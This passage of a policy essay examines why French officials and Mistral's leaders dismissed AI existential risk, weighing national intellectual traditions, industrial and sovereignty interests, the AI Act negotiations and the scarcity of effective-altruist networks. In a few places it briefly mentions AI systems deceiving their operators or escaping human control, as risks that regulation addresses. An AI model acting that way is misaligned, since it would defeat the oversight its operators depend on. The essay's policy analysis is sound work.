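Jean-Pierre Dupuy's *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), usually translated as "enlightened catastrophism", argues that people often fail to act on a disaster they know is coming because they do not believe what they know. The disaster seems impossible until it happens, and afterwards it seems to have been possible all along, even normal. More information does not solve this problem, so Dupuy criticises the precautionary principle for treating it as a lack of scientific certainty. He proposes that people treat the catastrophe as a future that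 is already fixed, and act to prevent it.

If people who believe a catastrophe is coming manage to prevent it, then it was never their future, and the belief that moved them to act was false. Dupuy admits this paradox and tries to contain it by leaving the catastrophe a small chance of happening, somewhat as nuclear deterrence depends on a war that could still break out. Whether or not this works, his doctrine is strongly at odds with Bouverot's statement that there was no evidence of loss of control "today", because Dupuy expects people not to believe in the danger beforehand.

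He came close to the subject of AI. In work on nanotechnology from 2004, he warned that designers of self-organising technologies would be tempted to start processes they could not control, and might even see doing so as their task.

French law also contains a version of this caution. In 2005 France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution, for serious and irreversible damage to the environment. Bengio, who was born in Paris but made his career in Montreal, appeals to the same principle for AI. He argues that uncertainty calls for humility and precaution because nobody has arguments strong enough to rule out the danger. A French official who wanted to take AI existential risk seriously could have borrowed his reasoning and cited the constitution in support.

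The national culture can therefore support alarm as well as dismissal. Dupuy and Mensch even attended the same school, the École polytechnique. A shared culture cannot explain why they differ, so something else must determine which part of it people draw on. One answer is that rationalists predominate in ministries and laboratories, while catastrophists find their readers among environmentalists and in humanities departments. If so, much of the explanation lies in institutions, which are the subject of the industrial and incentive explanations.

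France's treatment of earlier technologies raises the same doubt. It built its electricity supply around nuclear reactors despite a lively catastrophist literature about them. In 2008 it banned the cultivation of a genetically modified maize sold by Monsanto, citing precaution. The culture was the same in both cases, but the reactors were a national industry and the maize belonged to an American company. Two technologies are a tiny sample, and French farmers and environmentalists had campaigned hard against the maize. Still, it would be hard to predict from philosophy alone which of the two France would embrace.

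### Comparative studies of AI debates

The best-designed comparison is *Shaping 21st Century AI*, a collaboration between teams in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. According to the project page of HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the teams set out to trace AI controversies from 2012 to 2021 in the media, policy documents, and research publications and communities. This design would suit the cultural explanation because it separates what a country's journalists say from what its officials and scientists say. But the period ended before ChatGPT and the extinction statement of 2023, so the material cannot show how the four countries reacted to either.

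Tsimpoukis reports that Gourlet and colleagues, French members of the collaboration, mapped the AI issues covered in the French press and separated abstract critiques of AI from local controversies about particular systems. Dandurand and colleagues, who are Canadian members, found that the Canadian press covered AI controversies in generic terms and with little criticism. Neither result concerns existential risk, but in January 2024 the Berlin institute held an evening event called "Not my Existential Risk!", which suggests that impatience with the subject was not confined to France.

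*Talking AI into being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. It found that the four governments made nearly the same argument: AI was inevitable and would disrupt everything, other countries were racing ahead, and so national leaders had to act. The futures they promised differed a great deal, and the paper linked those differences to each country's culture, politics and economy. The study did not measure belief in existential risk, but it suggests that national traditions influenced the futures governments promised more than their argument for acting.

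Studies of the press suggest something similar. Tsimpoukis collected 13,795 articles published in nine French national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022, and used software to group passages by the words that occur together. About half of the articles came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, so the sample leans towards commerce. Risk became a distinct theme in 2015, when an open letter on autonomous weapons, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, drew wide coverage. Between 2016 and 2019, passages about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the material. Another 18% dealt with the international economy of AI and the American and Chinese technology giants.

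From 2020 the newspapers divided along political lines. *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *La Croix* and *L'Humanité* wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *La Tribune* and *Le Figaro* wrote more about innovation and economics. This division makes it hard to attribute their coverage to a single national culture, especially a Cartesian one.

Industry also influences press coverage of AI outside France. Tsimpoukis cites a 2018 study by Brennen and colleagues, which found that industry announcements dominated British reporting on AI, and a 2020 study by Vergeer, which found a similar result for the Dutch press. In 2023, the British government hosted a summit on catastrophic risks from AI. The British press had not resisted the industry's view of AI, so such resistance cannot explain why the government held the summit.

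Tsimpoukis found apocalyptic talk about AI on French-language Facebook, where it made up 5.23% of the material from 2016 to 2019. The pages most associated with it dealt with mysticism and literature, and some posts listed an AI takeover alongside zombies and extraterrestrials. In the next period, conspiracy theories made up 9.38%, many of them about vaccines. This might have helped make AI existential risk disreputable among educated French people, who could have first encountered the idea alongside such material. But the study counted themes and did not measure readers' reactions, and English-language Facebook probably had at least as much material of this kind.

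None of these studies measured whether people think AI could destroy humanity, but a recent survey came closer. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, conducted in early 2026. The survey was about military AI, but in one item respondents rated how far they agreed that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. These were the answers from the eight democracies surveyed:

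| Country | Mean agreement (1 to 7) | What the local wording said AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | could pose existential threats |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | could pose existential threats |
| United States | 5.59 | could pose existential threats |
| Finland | 5.54 | could cause existential threats |
| Spain | 5.40 | could pose an existential threat |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | could threaten human survival |
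| Germany | 5.03 | will pose an existential threat |
| Italy | 4.85 | could pose threats to human survival |

France comes first, although its lead over Britain and the United States is too small to be meaningful with about 900 answers from each country. The three lowest scores all come from countries where the statement was stronger than in the English version, so the gap between France and Italy or Germany may be partly due to wording. People may also agree with a statement about "unchecked" development without much thought. Even so, the French public shows no sign of finding the idea foreign, so if French culture makes existential risk seem absurd, it has to be the culture of an elite rather than of the French in general.

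### The form of the dismissal

The cultural explanation is strongest when it treats French intellectual traditions as only part of the cause. On this view, the traditions supplied the vocabulary for dismissing AI existential risk and made dismissal respectable, so people who had other reasons to dismiss the risk could do so easily.

An American sceptic and the French AI Commission both dismissed existential risk, but they worried about different things. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, which a Georgetown University academic wrote after the Paris summit, called existential fears a distraction from real and urgent risks. It listed chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-experts, disinformation, and offensive cyber capabilities, and he praised the British and American safety institutes for concentrating on them. The French commission, as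 Pouget summarised it, emphasised concentrated power over AI, disruption to work, and the erasure of languages and cultures. One article and one report cannot establish a national difference, but culture is well placed to explain a difference of this kind.

Elite schools are one way these traditions could shape views of AI. Mensch and Lample both studied at the École polytechnique, which has trained engineers for the French state since the Revolution, and Bouverot attended the École normale supérieure. Graduates of such schools move between ministries, state companies and private firms, and they can take pride in a history of successful large projects. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht described how engineers after the Second World War tied nuclear power to the recovery of national greatness. Sabatou still reasoned this way at the OPECST meeting, citing high-speed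 trains and nuclear plants as proof that France could build its own AI industry. People with this background can hear a warning that engineers may lose control of a technology as a criticism of their competence.

The mechanism does not fit every case. LeCun went to ESIEE, a less prestigious engineering school, and has spent most of his career in North America. Dupuy attended the École polytechnique and became a catastrophist. A few well-placed individuals may also have mattered more than any shared schooling, since two persuasive members could sway a small committee in any country. *Introduction to French AI Policy* points out that LeCun and Mensch both sat on the government's committee on generative AI.

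Even the stronger version of the theory explains less than it may seem to. If a minister has to choose between backing a French AI company and heeding a warning, familiar phrases about science fiction and American ideology make it easier to defend backing the company in public, but they do not explain why the minister wanted to back it. The theory can explain why the dismissal was so confident and had so few consequences for the speakers, and perhaps why French sceptics kept using the same language when their premises changed. Mistral's leaders, for example, gave up their doubts about AGI in 2026 but went on calling its dangers fiction.

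### What the explanation predicts elsewhere

The original version of this explanation, in which intellectual traditions cause dismissal, makes predictions that could easily prove false. French-speaking Belgians and Swiss read many of the same authors and follow much of the same media as the French, but their countries have no company like Mistral and no Gaullist foreign policy. If the explanation is right, their elites should dismiss AI existential risk about as readily as French elites do, and more readily than their Dutch-speaking and German-speaking compatriots, who live under the same national governments. Quebec's elites should also lean towards dismissal, but Bengio's prominence there makes the effect of intellectual traditions hard to isolate.

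If intellectual traditions explain the French dismissal, German elites should be less dismissive. Hans Jonas, one of Germany's best-known philosophers of technology, argued in 1979 that people should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of success, and Dupuy built on his work. British elites should be the least dismissive, because the idea is partly British. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Italy, Spain and the Netherlands lack the French combination of traditions, so their elites should also be less dismissive than the French. If Italian or Spanish leaders mock the risk as freely as French leaders do, that would be evidence against the fourth premise.

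Intellectual traditions change over generations. If they explain French dismissal of AI existential risk, that dismissal should have been visible well before Mistral existed, as Ganascia's book suggests it was, and a summer of bad AI incidents should barely change it. A sudden change in the French position would point to a cause that can change quickly.

A cleaner test would look at people who left France. Sabatou told his colleagues that in San Francisco the OPECST delegation met a community of French graduates of the selective grandes écoles who had moved there for looser rules. They had the same teachers as their classmates in Paris. If the schools teach people to dismiss existential risk, these emigrants should dismiss it too. If they instead hold whatever view is usual among their American colleagues, where people work matters more than what they read as students.

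The version of this explanation that concerns the form of dismissal predicts more about the words people use than about how many of them dismiss the risk. German or Spanish officials who dismiss it would give their own reasons and point to other dangers instead, with fewer references to transhumanism or the defence of the national language. French people who do come to fear AI would draw on the same French traditions, and talk about human dignity and the power of a few companies over thought before they mention rogue superintelligence. Salmon's speech at the OPECST meeting fits this pattern, but he was one senator, and he may have been describing what worried him most.

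## Industrial interest and national independence as an explanation

In June 2023, while American AI executives were warning Washington that their technology might destroy humanity, Emmanuel Macron told the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, "We're going to invest like crazy". Vanham (2023), who was in the audience, noticed the contrast. Macron shared the stage with Arthur Mensch, whose company, Mistral, was a few weeks old, had no product and had just raised $113 million.

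The company wanted light rules, and the state wanted AI that did not come from the United States or China. These aims are separate causes, and the evidence for each is different, but people tend to treat them as one because the same policy so often served both.

### The premises

According to the company version of the explanation:

1. Mistral would lose money or freedom if governments treated the most capable models as a possible catastrophe.
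2. Its leaders dismiss the risk at least partly for that reason.
3. French officials took the dismissal from them, or repeated it for their benefit.

According to the independence version:

1. The French state wants to obtain advanced AI without needing permission from Washington or Beijing.
2. French officials believe that rules against extreme risks would make this harder.
3. They respond by denying the risk, when they could have accepted it and asked for different rules.

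In the independence version, officials would reach the same position without lobbying from Mensch or anyone else at Mistral. The company version doesn't require the state to care about independence, since jobs and tax revenue would be reason enough to help.

The company and the state sometimes want different things. 24 Chasa's *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian version of Océane Herrero's 2026 investigation for Politico, describes alarm in Paris in 2025 over reports that Apple might buy Mistral. The Élysée and the French embassy in Washington asked the company whether the reports were true. A sale could have made the founders very rich, but the state would have lost its champion. In July 2026 a parliamentary report proposed a "golden share" that would give the state a say over any sale, according to Lautier's *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?* But the company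 and the state have mostly agreed on safety rules, and the best-documented example is the negotiation of the EU's AI Act.

### The AI Act negotiations of 2023

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 proposed to regulate AI according to its use. A system for ranking job applicants would face strict duties, and a spam filter almost none. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme well, because a single model could do both jobs. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted for duties on foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many purposes. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. They would also have to test their models with independent experts, document them and register them in an EU database.

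Mensch objected the same day, at VivaTech. According to French Tech Journal's transcript, he called regulation necessary but saw "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation" in the Parliament's approach. He asked Macron how France and Europe planned to let European champions emerge.

In a public post that November, he made a fuller argument. The AI Act had begun as a law on product safety, he wrote, but a foundation model is more like a programming language than a product. He wanted lawmakers to put the duties on the makers of applications, who would then demand trustworthy models from their suppliers. This approach is reasonable for many harms, because a model that writes advertisements and a model that screens patients need different checks. It works less well if the danger comes from the model itself. A firm that builds a tax assistant has neither the means nor much reason to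 find out whether the underlying model would deceive its operators.

Cédric O represented Mistral in Brussels. He had been treasurer of Macron's first presidential campaign and then minister for digital affairs until May 2022, and he joined Mistral as a co-founding adviser. 24 Chasa reports that he intervened in the negotiations on the company's behalf and that some legislators accused him of a conflict of interest. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, said it was normal for Mistral to lobby, but that the company was defending its business and not the general interest.

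O had not always opposed strict rules. In 2020, when he was a minister, he and his Dutch counterpart called for a European authority to control the largest technology companies. Those companies were mostly American, while the duties proposed in 2023 would also have applied to Mistral. His change of position therefore fits both versions of the explanation.

By late October 2023 the negotiators had roughly agreed on tiered rules, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for the most capable. On 10 November French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left the meeting early. About a week later the three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper (an informal discussion document), which Euractiv (2023) obtained.

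France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *AI Act* (2023) by Table.Media, which had a copy of their proposal. Companies would choose whether to sign a code, and it would bind those that did, with no penalties at first (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). Developers would publish data sheets with information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe.

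Reuters reported that the text also rejected the Parliament's suggestion that a code should at first bind only the largest providers, most of them American. The three governments argued that customers might trust smaller European companies less if the code did not cover them. Their position is surprising if the purpose was simply to spare Mistral any duties. But the duties were so light that signing would have required little of Mistral and made it look more trustworthy, so the governments' position may have served the company too.

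None of these reports mentions human extinction, but the governments made a claim that bears on it. TechInformed quoted them as writing that the inherent risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself". Loss of control would be a risk in the technology itself, because the system would be acting against its operator's intentions whatever its intended use. Less than three weeks earlier, all three governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of unintended problems of control.

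On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure. The negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and summarise its training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that GPT-4 had probably passed and Mistral's models had not.

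France and its partners got part of what they wanted in the AI Act. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties behind it are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that break them. The law's preamble lists problems of control among the systemic risks. Three days after negotiators agreed on the law, Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. His complaint was about competition and did not depend on denying any danger. France approved the law in February 2024.

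### Contact and influence

Mistral certainly has contacts with the state. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, invested in Mistral's record first funding round. Mensch and O both sat on the government's expert committee on AI with LeCun and Gaël Varoquaux, who had supervised Mensch's doctorate. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience that Macron had offered to call large French companies himself to find backers for a partnership with Mistral (24 Chasa). In November 2026 Mensch denied that Mistral was Macron's "personal project" but called the president's support very useful (Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026)).

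Contact with Mistral influenced French officials only if they would have acted differently without it. The strongest evidence would be an official saying so, or a passage from a Mistral memo reappearing in a government paper. The closest evidence on record is that Mensch and the three governments all argued that the law should regulate applications. But they could all have taken that idea from the Commission's 2021 draft, which was based on it and was written before Mistral existed.

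Macron was also sympathetic from the start. When Mensch asked his question at VivaTech, the president answered by citing the €1.5 billion AI plan that France had adopted five years earlier. He already wanted French AI companies and did not need Mistral, then a month old, to persuade him. Mistral may still have helped French ministers argue against rules on foundation models, because from 2023 they could point to an existing French company instead of the hope of one. On the available evidence, Mistral probably made the French position firmer and more specific but did not create it.

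Even proof that Mistral wrote the French position would not complete the argument, because lobbying against a rule is not the same as dismissing the risk behind it. A government can believe in a danger and still judge that a particular law would cost too much or do too little. The negotiations support the company version's first premise, that Mistral had something to lose. They provide little evidence for the second, because nobody outside the company knows why its leaders find the risk unconvincing.

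In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. That same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control over them, a danger Mensch later called science fiction.

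### Who gains from alarm

Mensch's charge that American companies use fear to block competitors rests on a sound but limited economic argument. Suppose a law requires every developer of advanced models to spend €10 million a year on testing, documents and lawyers. (All figures here are invented.) That is 0.1% of revenue for a leading company with revenue of €10 billion, but 20% for a follower with revenue of €50 million. If the follower was making a profit of €5 million, it now loses €5 million a year and may stop developing models. Suppose half of its sales, €25 million, then go to the leader, which keeps €15 million after its costs on those sales. After paying the €10 million for compliance, the leader is €5 million better off than it was without the law.

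In this example, the leader gains from any alarm that leads to the law, while the follower gains from calm. Both could follow these incentives and still be sincere, because people find it easy to believe what suits them.

The result depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If they exempt companies below a certain size, the leader still pays €10 million and the follower pays nothing, so the follower should welcome alarm about AI risk. A ban on training anything more capable than today's best model would help the follower even more, because it could catch up while the leader was barred from advancing. The AI Act's heavier duties work roughly like the exemption. In 2023 they would have applied to OpenAI long before Mistral, yet the French government resisted even this tiered approach.

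One possible reason is that Mistral intended to cross the threshold soon. Another is that the company publishes the weights of many of its models, so it could not recall the copies if regulators demanded it. Such a demand would hurt an open developer of any size, even one as rich as Meta. Open release may therefore explain Mistral's position better than fixed costs do.

OpenAI and Anthropic profit from AI far more than Mistral does, yet their leaders warn about its dangers, so the cruder claim that people who profit from AI play down its dangers is wrong. Defenders of the industrial explanation have to argue instead that leading companies benefit from alarm about AI, while those behind them benefit from calm. This is Mensch's own position, and Mistral adopted it as a company on 15 September 2026, when it accused some in the industry of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market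 position (Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026)).

But these warnings came before the people giving them had a leading market position to protect. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's founders were worried about dangerous AI in 2021, when their company had no product and was well behind OpenAI. Elon Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023, while he was setting up an AI company that would start far behind its competitors. Commercial advantage cannot have created these beliefs, although it may have made them more convenient to hold and publicise.

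OpenAI's lobbying is harder to interpret. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had privately asked EU officials to lighten the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose systems while publicly calling for regulation. A company that wanted rules to crush smaller rivals would be unlikely to do this. A sceptic might answer that OpenAI wanted to look concerned about risk without being strictly regulated. Altman's defenders could say that he wanted strict rules only for future models, as he had told the US Senate, and light ones for existing models.

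In June 2026 alarm hurt a leading AI company and helped a follower. When Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, Anthropic lost customers, and Mistral could offer Europeans models that Washington could not cut off in the same way. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars in Mistral's European computing infrastructure, and Reuters wrote that the order had made independence more urgent, according to Patria.cz's *Microsoft investuje miliardy dolarů do infrastruktury francouzského Mistralu*. Mistral gained from an export restriction rather than a safety rule, so this case doesn't refute the example with the €10 million law. It does show that alarm helps leaders only if governments respond to it in particular ways.

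A fair standard for both sides would treat a commercial interest as a reason to check a claim, never as proof that it is false or insincere. Breton's remark about Mistral in 2023 was much the same as Mensch's remark about OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and anyone who accepts one should accept the other. In each case, the claim deserves more suspicion if it changes whenever the speaker's interest changes, and less if the speaker loses something by making it.

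Neither side does especially well on that test. Mensch's reasons for reassurance changed when Mistral began to pursue AGI, but he continued to offer reassurance. Anthropic's warnings predate its success, but they also help it sell its products, because a company known for caution benefits if customers think careless AI is the main danger. Mistral benefits if they think the main danger is dependence on a few American companies, because it sells an alternative. Mensch said in October 2026 that this concentration was the main risk (ABC Color).

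### Pouget's argument

In July 2024, when Paris was preparing its own summit, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Britain and the United States had turned AI into a security issue. He wrote that other countries that accepted this view would also tend to accept the controls that came with it, which could leave AI development to the American companies that already led. He thought Paris was therefore promoting openness and innovation at least partly to oppose the security agenda.

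His best example is an American executive order of October 2023, which required American cloud companies to tell their government when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. The official concern was dangerous models, but the French AI Commission saw an attempt to slow foreign developers down, spy on them and strengthen American domination. Pouget pointed out that the order imposed reporting duties on American AI companies too, but this did not seem to reassure the Commission. Even so, a French company that rents American computers would have to let a foreign government know what it was training, and a French official could object to that without any influence from Mensch.

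The argument explains the French government's resistance to the security agenda better than its dismissal of the risk. A government that feared American control could have accepted that the danger was real and argued that it was too serious to leave to the United States. The AI Commission came close to this when it proposed a world organisation with binding standards. Pouget himself advised France to offer its own plan for dealing with AI's risks, because only rejecting the Anglo-American framing would not win many allies. He also warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not just protecting its would-be national champions.

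Denying the risk is the easiest way to reject American rules, because the case for them depends on the danger being real. A government that accepts the danger has to design alternative rules, find partners and explain why its own developers may carry on in the meantime. This plausibly explains the independence version's third premise, but no official has described making this choice, so it remains an inference from what would have been convenient.

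### Gaullism as interest and tradition

Pouget placed France's position in the tradition of Charles de Gaulle, who kept some distance from both superpowers during the Cold War. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let the French atomic energy agency import one of the most powerful American computers, which could have helped with nuclear weapons work. De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. It cost a great deal of public money and produced no lasting rival to IBM.

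Sixty years later Washington again cut France off from advanced machines for security reasons. France's wish to keep this from happening again is an ordinary national interest that needs no special philosophy to explain it. That fear is also well founded. Standart's *Европа е в AI капан* reports that when journalists asked the economy minister, Roland Lescure, whether the Trump administration might use access to AI models as leverage over Europe, he answered with one word, "unpredictability".

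Industrial interest alone doesn't explain why France sought independence so early. Germany and the Netherlands depended on American technology just as much, but for decades they minded less and changed course only when the danger became obvious. By the autumn of 2026, the German government planned to make the country a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to help set up at least three leading European laboratories, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. The interest seems to be common to European countries, while the readiness to pay for independence before anyone threatens it is a French tradition. If so, the wish for independence gives only partial support to both the industrial and the cultural explanation.

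However, Gaullism doesn't naturally lead to dismissing AI existential risk. De Gaulle took nuclear weapons so seriously that he insisted France have its own, and in 1963 he refused to join the test-ban treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated. A Gaullist who believed in the risk from AI could likewise want French laboratories able to study dangerous systems and French officials writing the treaty. Gaullism therefore gives reason to expect that France will resist rules written elsewhere and object less to rules written in Paris, but it doesn't show what France will think of the danger. The Paris Call of November 2026, which Macron hosted and Mistral signed, fits this expectation, since its signatories agreed to evaluate loss-of-control scenarios that the organisers of the 2025 summit had left off the agenda. The serious incidents of that summer could also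 explain the change.

The French pursuit of independence has been selective. Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron* quotes the president in June 2025 calling Mistral's new cloud platform, which runs on Nvidia's American chips, "our fight for sovereignty". Macron said that France still wanted to work with American, Chinese and Korean suppliers, but by choice and without depending on them. A month earlier, Mistral, Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati investment fund MGX had created a joint venture for a huge AI campus near Paris (ChannelNews' *MGX, BPI France, Mistral AI et Nvidia créent une coentreprise*). Some members of the European Parliament had already felt deceived in February 2024, when Mistral, which had talked to them a great deal about European champions, announced a partnership with Microsoft weeks after the AI Act compromise.

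Independence has also taken priority over at least one present-day safety concern. The French government planned to introduce Mistral's technology across the civil service for the sake of sovereignty. The Next Web reported that Estonian researchers ranked Mistral's best model about 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation. A state that accepts this weakness to have control over its supplier is unlikely to give up that control because of a danger it considers remote.

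### What was at stake by late 2026

Both interests had grown a lot since VivaTech. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion from investors including Samsung and the European Union, at a valuation of over €21 billion (24 Chasa). It expected revenue of at least €1 billion that year, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN, which cited Bloomberg. In June it had announced up to 200 megawatts of computing capacity at the campus near Paris, starting with 96 (Standart). The French government also held an indirect stake in the company, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), so it would lose money as well as prestige if Mistral failed.

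In a November video, Macron proposed mobilising about €50 billion over five years and reaching one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, so that Mistral could stay among the developers of frontier models (ABC Color). That is five times the capacity announced in June. The €50 billion is also roughly 75 times the €655 million for AI that the government had announced that month, a sum that Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) called derisory compared with American spending. Macron would leave office in spring 2027, so others would have to find most of the money.

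On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought eight European companies to the Élysée. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and the European Commission was preparing a fund that could buy shares in AI companies (Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026)). Macron admitted that the projects had no fixed timetables or budgets yet (UNN).

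Mistral still trailed the leading AI companies. By the spring it had raised about $3.1 billion in total, less than its American rivals were prepared to spend in a year, Forbes Hrvatska calculated in *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo*. Its October 2026 model competed well with open Chinese models on several tasks but did not match the best American systems, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l’IA*. The German search engine Ecosia had replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones that cost half as much and worked better (DCNews). Such a company depends heavily on customers who value independence, although Mensch denied that they had to accept lower quality or higher prices to get it.

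Mistral also had almost no European rivals left. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that German and British start-ups that had once looked like rivals had faltered or stopped making major models by January 2025. French officials disliked depending on one company, and Lescure said that if European AI came down to Mistral, "we are lost". But until there are other such companies, almost any rule that slows Mistral also slows the state's plan for independence. This makes the two versions much harder to tell apart in 2026 than in 2023.

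### Predictions for other countries and earlier years

The company version predicts that officials will dismiss the risk if their country has a developer that trails the leaders, and will do so much less if it has none. Germany's Aleph Alpha was such a developer until 2024, when it moved away from building its own models. German officials should have played the risk down in 2023 and had less reason to do so afterwards. Spanish officials had no comparable company to protect and should have dismissed the risk less than the French throughout. Britain's most important laboratory, Google DeepMind, was one of the leaders, so British officials had less reason to play the risk down. In the Netherlands, any shift towards dismissal should have come after September 2025, when ASML became a major shareholder in Mistral.

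According to the independence version, fear of foreign control matters more than a country's own AI industry. If so, the French should have been unusually dismissive for as long as they were unusually worried about American suppliers. That worry has spread to Berlin and The Hague since June 2026. If it causes dismissal, officials there should have begun to sound more like Mensch. If they have instead become keener on European models and more concerned about losing control of them, the wish for independence does not lead to dismissal by itself.

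The company version also implies that if Mistral ever catches up with the American leaders, its executives should find the warnings more persuasive, because fixed compliance costs would then burden its smaller rivals more than Mistral.

The best period for testing the two versions against each other is the years before Mistral was founded in April 2023. If the company's interest was decisive, French officials should have had no particular objection to duties on general-purpose models during those years, and should have turned against them within months of its founding. If independence was decisive, they should have been unreceptive to concerns about AI existential risk since at least 2018, when Macron was already promoting openness in AI, and least receptive when the proposed remedy came from Washington or London.

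## The absence of effective-altruist money and networks as an explanation

The French policy worker who proposed the network explanation in mid-2024 started from the observation that Britain, Canada and the United States also have sceptics about AI existential risk. Sceptics were advising the French government, but if other governments heard from similar people and still took the risk seriously, the sceptics alone could not explain the French position. On this view, French officials might well have listened if more people had made the opposite case.

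The writer knew some of this first-hand from working with the government, but also belonged to the small group of people in France who worry about AI risk. The explanation favors that group because it implies that their arguments would be well received if officials heard them, and that someone should fund more people to make them. This is a reason to check the claim more carefully, just as Mistral's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims more carefully.

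### How money is supposed to reach ministers

Suppose an official has three weeks to draft a chapter on AI risk and a list of experts to call. To get on that list, a person worried about loss of control has to speak French, know enough about machine learning to argue with someone like LeCun, and have a job that leaves time for unpaid hearings. Universities and companies rarely hire people for this, so donors have to pay for courses that train specialists, and then for organisations that employ some of them to write briefings and answer consultations. Once a few officials know and trust these specialists, other officials start calling them. Without this funding, the official can still read an open letter from Hinton and Bengio, but nobody in the room disagrees when a sceptic calls it nonsense.

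Outside France, much of the money for AI safety has come from effective altruists. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most organisations in the field depend on donors who fear advanced AI and very often have strong ties to the movement. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into such work since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. The researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they share offices, friends and sometimes houses. Some have taken government jobs. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

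### Effective altruists per million people

The usual source for the size of the effective-altruist movement in each country is a survey run by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. The *EA Survey 2018* gives no total for France, but its other figures are enough to work out a range.

The survey had 2,607 respondents. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* later noted that about 22% of them lived outside the top five countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada), which makes roughly 574 people. France had the seventh-largest group among them, behind Switzerland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and the Czech Republic, so it had at most a seventh of the 574, or about 82 people.

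The upper limit is lower still, because the 574 also includes respondents from countries ranked below France. Nine of those countries had at least ten respondents each, and another 53 had at least one. Subtracting these respondents, at least 143 in total, leaves at most 431, and a seventh of that is about 62. France was one of the 21 countries with ten or more respondents, so its total was between 10 and 62.

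For several other countries, the number of respondents in particular cities gives a minimum. Rethink Priorities counted 16 in Oslo and 10 in Trondheim, so Norway had at least 26. Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden all ranked above Norway, so they had at least 26 too. Dividing by each country's population in 2018 gives these densities:

| Country | Respondents | Population (millions) | Respondents per million |
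|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 422 | 66.4 | 6.4 |
| Norway | at least 26 | 5.3 | at least 4.9 |
| Switzerland | at least 26 | 8.5 | at least 3.1 |
| Sweden | at least 26 | 10.2 | at least 2.5 |
| Germany | about 182 | 83 | 2.2 |
| Netherlands | at least 26 | 17.2 | at least 1.5 |
| Czech Republic | at least 16 | 10.6 | at least 1.5 |
| France | 10 to 62 | 67 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Even at the top of its range, France had less than half Germany's density of respondents and about a seventh of Britain's. The city of Oxford had 56 respondents, nearly as many as the maximum for all of France.

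People chose whether to take the survey, and they mostly heard about it through the movement's own channels. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that this biases the sample. A French effective altruist who followed only French-language groups might never have seen it, and in a small country one keen organiser can get nearly every member to respond. So the exact figures for Norway or Switzerland do not mean much. The gap between France and Britain is harder to attribute to response rates, since British effective altruists would have to have been about seven times as likely to respond as French ones.

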